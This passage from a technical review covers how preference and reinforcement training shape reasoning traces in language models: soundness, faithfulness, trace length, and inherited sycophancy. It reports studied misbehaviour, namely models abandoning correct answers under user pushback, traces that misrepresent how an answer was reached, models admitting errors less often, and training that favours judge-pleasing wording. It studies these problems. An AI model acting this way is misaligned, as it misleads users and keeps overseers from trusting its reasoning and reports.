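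They also repeated the training recipe and tracked the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. It began rising within the first few steps and continued to rise slowly. After 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. They used an eight-billion-parameter model to judge each trace several times, and checked its judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems. This is reasonable evidence that RLVR makes reasoning sounder than the base model's. They didn't test RFT or DPO, so it doesn't show that RLVR does this better than either.

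Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions that they had corrupted in one of three ways. In one version, they altered a calculation and carried the error through to the final answer. In another, they did the same but restored the right answer at the end, so the solution would pass an answer check. In the third, they kept the steps correct and changed only the answer. The solutions with faulty steps and a right answer did the least damage to the model, and those with correct steps and a wrong answer did the most.

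Averaged over all versions, accuracy with two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupt. GRPO then raised it to about 60% whatever the level of corruption, and the worst starting point ended only 1.8 points below the clean one. Misra and colleagues measured only the answers, but the steps presumably improved as well, because a model this small probably can't solve many multi-step problems without mostly valid working. However, their artificial errors usually lead to wrong answers, which makes them much easier for GRPO to remove than errors that happen to lead to correct ones.

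Preference pairs can be labelled without checking whether the answers are correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO on every combination of right and wrong responses, including pairs where both are right or both are wrong. Correctness contributed to what the model learned but didn't dominate it, and much of the signal came from the quality of the reasoning.

Mang and colleagues instead changed the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model was trained to grade each solution against the scheme from 0 to 10. With this reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because fuller solutions contain more steps that can go wrong. Gemini also judged which of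 the final solutions were sound, but a human check found no bias towards the new model. Whenever a judge scores the trace itself, as here or in the critics that screen traces for fine-tuning, training may favour wording that the judge scores highly.

### Sound reasoning that doesn't drive the answer

A trace can be sound and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If a model recalls the answer to a familiar problem and then writes a valid derivation, the answer didn't depend on that derivation. A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Neither an answer check nor a judge that only reads the text can measure faithfulness.

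*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At the largest size, the models were about equally accurate on GSM8K, at 75.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for DPO. GRPO scored higher on both measures of faithfulness. It scored 0.491 to DPO's 0.314 on whether the trace logically supports a reference explanation, and 0.748 to 0.576 on another model's rating of the trace's coherence and correctness. Neither measure tests what drove the answer, so both measure how good the text is.

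The comparison is weak evidence even about the text. It used only 200 test questions, and the two methods used different training data. The shared settings also suited some models badly. For example, the three-billion-parameter GRPO model solved just 5.5% of the problems.

Developers could base the preference label directly on faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes sampling several traces per question, scoring each with a faithfulness metric, and running DPO with the most faithful trace preferred to the least faithful. Because the metrics take a lot of computation, the method trains on fixed pairs rather than online.

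Preference training may also make a model less likely to acknowledge errors. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) found that DPO on reasoning traces raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6% but made the model acknowledge errors less often. DPO on checking candidate solutions had the same side effect, even though it was meant to teach the model to verify solutions and acknowledge errors in them.

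### How length enters the loss

DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Suppose the preferred trace has 2,000 tokens and the rejected one 8,000, and training makes every token in both about 0.1% less likely. The log-ratios become −2 and −8. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437 although the model has learned nothing about the problem. When the shorter trace is preferred, training can thus easily reduce the loss by making both traces less likely, which is the kind of displacement described in the last section. Making every token slightly more likely has the same effect on the loss when the longer trace is preferred.

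This doesn't by itself make the model write less, because the length of a response depends on how readily the model stops. Suppose that after finding an answer, a model finishes with probability 10% at each paragraph break and otherwise adds another paragraph of checking. It adds nine paragraphs on average. Now take a pair in which the preferred trace stops at the first break and the rejected one adds ten paragraphs before it stops. If h is the chance of stopping at a break, the difference between their log-probabilities is

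log h − [10 log(1 − h) + log h] = −10 log(1 − h)

Raising h from 10% to 20% cuts the average number of extra paragraphs from nine to four. The difference in log-probability grows only from 1.05 to 2.23, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.636. Length can therefore change a great deal before the loss falls much.

Length normalisation, which SimPO and ORPO use, removes the first effect, because a uniform change in token probabilities moves both averages equally. It also weakens the second, because the ten decisions to continue are a tiny part of an average over thousands of tokens, so the loss puts less pressure on them unless its scale is much larger.

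Reinforcement learning can change the length of responses even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" in their theorem with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long traces are right more often, GRPO gives them a positive advantage on average, and the model writes more of them. The model may then overthink easy problems, writing long traces where the extra text doesn't help.

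### Shortening traces on purpose

Developers can use the same effect to cut costs. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, used DPO to shorten its traces. According to *ChainPrune*, the preferred trace is the shortest one with a correct answer, and the rejected traces are either correct but at least 1.5 times as long, or both wrong and longer.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, used only problems that their model, a seven-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, had solved in all 16 attempts. They preferred the shortest attempt to the longest. Every trace was right, so an answer check would have produced no pairs at all. About 800 pairs and 50 updates were enough for their own method, which they call LCPO. The table compares it with other losses, giving accuracy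 in percent and the average number of tokens:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| SFT | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 91.8 | 3,750 | 92.9 | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 91.2 | 3,137 | 91.4 | 988 |
| LCPO | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

SimPO barely shortened the traces, as the argument about averaging suggests. LCPO also averages over tokens but shortened them most. Its loss is ORPO's comparison of odds without the SFT term. Hong, Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing that term, which they think interferes with learning a length preference. The odds probably help too, since they act like a high β on text the model wrote itself. SimPO might have done better with a higher β.

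Accuracy hardly changed, except that SFT lost 2.4 points on GSM8K. The small losses on MATH-500 could be chance, since the standard error with 500 problems is about 1.2 points. However, these benchmarks are easy for the model, and traces should be easiest to shorten where they contain the most unnecessary reasoning.

*ChainPrune* reports larger losses in accuracy after applying the Kimi recipe with plain DPO to the same seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500, from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, and from 31.3% to 17.0% on LiveCodeBench, although the training problems were all mathematical. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no consistent loss. Adding an NLL term on the preferred trace brought the larger model to 92.8% on MATH-500 and 55.8% on AIME 2024, with even shorter traces. The losses therefore seem to come mostly from plain DPO, not from short reasoning.

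Some of the reported savings are also smaller than they look. The recipe cut the average length of right answers on MATH-500 by 25%, but the average over all responses fell by only 12%. If the average leaves out wrong answers, a model that stops solving hard problems will seem more concise. On AIME 2024, the traces had 16% fewer tokens but 21% more steps, because the shortest text often split the work into many terse lines.

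*ChainPrune*'s own method merges equivalent steps from several traces and favours solutions that are short in both tokens and steps. With the NLL term, it scored 93.0% on MATH-500, only 0.2 points above the Kimi recipe with the same loss, but its traces were shorter. A panel of three judge models counted 43 faulty steps in its solutions, compared with 102 in the original model's. This was mainly because the solutions had about half as many steps; the error rate per step fell by only about 15%.

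### Habits of the models that wrote the pairs

In delta learning, one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, so any difference between the two models' responses correlates with the label. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that training on such pairs can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in them.

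One trait that models can pick up in training is sycophantic agreement, which here means giving up a right answer when the user objects. One study tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that every model in the study had answered correctly. The user then pushed back in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The instruction-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B changed 12% of its right answers to wrong ones after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning.

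The DPO data do not appear to encourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. A judge model classified 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a position the user had taken. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the preferred response just 10.6% of the time, so the visible content of the pairs, if anything, discourages agreeing with mistakes.

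About half of the pairs came from delta learning, with preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35% in the main results and 38.1% in the detailed table. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%. The swapped model was also much worse in general, scoring 39% on MMLU instead of 58%, partly because many of its answers ran past the length limit. But the sycophancy test used only questions it could answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop in sycophancy.

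### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

Suppose teacher C writes every preferred response and teacher R every rejected one. Given one response from each, the odds that y₁ is the one from C are

[p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂)] / [p_R(y₁) p_C(y₂)]

The logarithm of these odds is the difference between log(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) and log(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward

r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

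The reward that best fits the labels therefore measures how much more likely C was than R to write a given response. DPO trains the policy towards responses that C was much more likely than R to write, whatever the developer meant by "preferred".

Qwen3-32B, the preferred teacher, gave in to pushback 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, a ratio of 22.5. If the reward carries over to these conversations, it is log 22.5, or about 3.1, for giving in and log(0.864/0.994), or −0.14, for standing firm. The reward favours giving in even though the preferred teacher usually stands firm, because the teachers' rates of giving in differ by a much larger ratio than their rates of standing firm. The student can therefore become more sycophantic than either teacher, as Olmo did. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred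 to one with two, and the trained model produced responses with 81.

The weak point in this argument is that the training pairs contain almost no pushback, so the student would have to extend what it learned about the two teachers on ordinary prompts to the test. Blank and colleagues checked this by training students on 15 other teacher pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 families, and found that the logarithm of the ratio predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). The table shows six pairs, including the original one, with rates in percent. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

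| Preferred teacher | Its rate | Rejected teacher | Its rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3 | Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2 | 0.1 | 21.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

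A preferred teacher that gave in 6.7% of the time produced a more sycophantic student than one that gave in 46.4% of the time, so the contrast between the preferred and rejected teachers matters more than the preferred teacher's own behaviour. The OLMo-2 pairs separate this effect from that of model size, a rival explanation because larger models in the study were often more sycophantic. In these pairs the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student's rate rose when the smaller model was preferred, not the larger. The Llama pair fits less well. Its teachers have almost the same rate, yet the student's rose by nine points, so something besides the ratio of the teachers' rates must also affect the student.

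Six other losses had the same effect on the full Olmo dataset. The rates were 34% for KTO, 39% for SimPO, 42% for IPO, 44% for ORPO, and 32% and 45% for two versions of anchored preference optimisation (APO). SFT on the preferred responses gave only 21%, less than half of DPO's rise. ORPO's high rate is surprising because its loss is often mostly SFT. Even a light penalty on rejected responses may be able to transmit the trait, although ORPO also ran at eight times DPO's learning rate.

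### Removing the trait

Filtering didn't help, because no small group of examples seems to be responsible for the sycophancy. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, measured in the model's internal activations, matched the change that DPO had made to its behaviour. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. Training on randomly chosen delta-learning pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, so sycophancy grew with the amount of data, much as ordinary preference learning does.

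Choosing different teachers looks more promising. The other large part of Olmo's data came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. Training on that part alone gave a rate of 21%. The DPO stage of Tülu 3, which also used a judge and a pool of models, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the Tülu pairs with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. They suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, but the same two teachers may differ in many other traits, and a developer would have to know which ones to measure.

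The size of the effect depends on the test. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO changed almost nothing. The models also had to reply to the pushback with a single letter, so they had no room to explain or disagree. Not every trait follows the teachers, either. Olmo 3 Think's instruction following got worse after DPO.

Blank and colleagues studied an instruction model, not a reasoning model, and only students with seven or eight billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs came from the same two teachers, so its long traces might transmit sycophancy too, but this is an inference. It could be wrong because the teachers may differ less, or in other ways, when they reason at length, and because a long trace gives the student a chance to check the user's objection before giving in.
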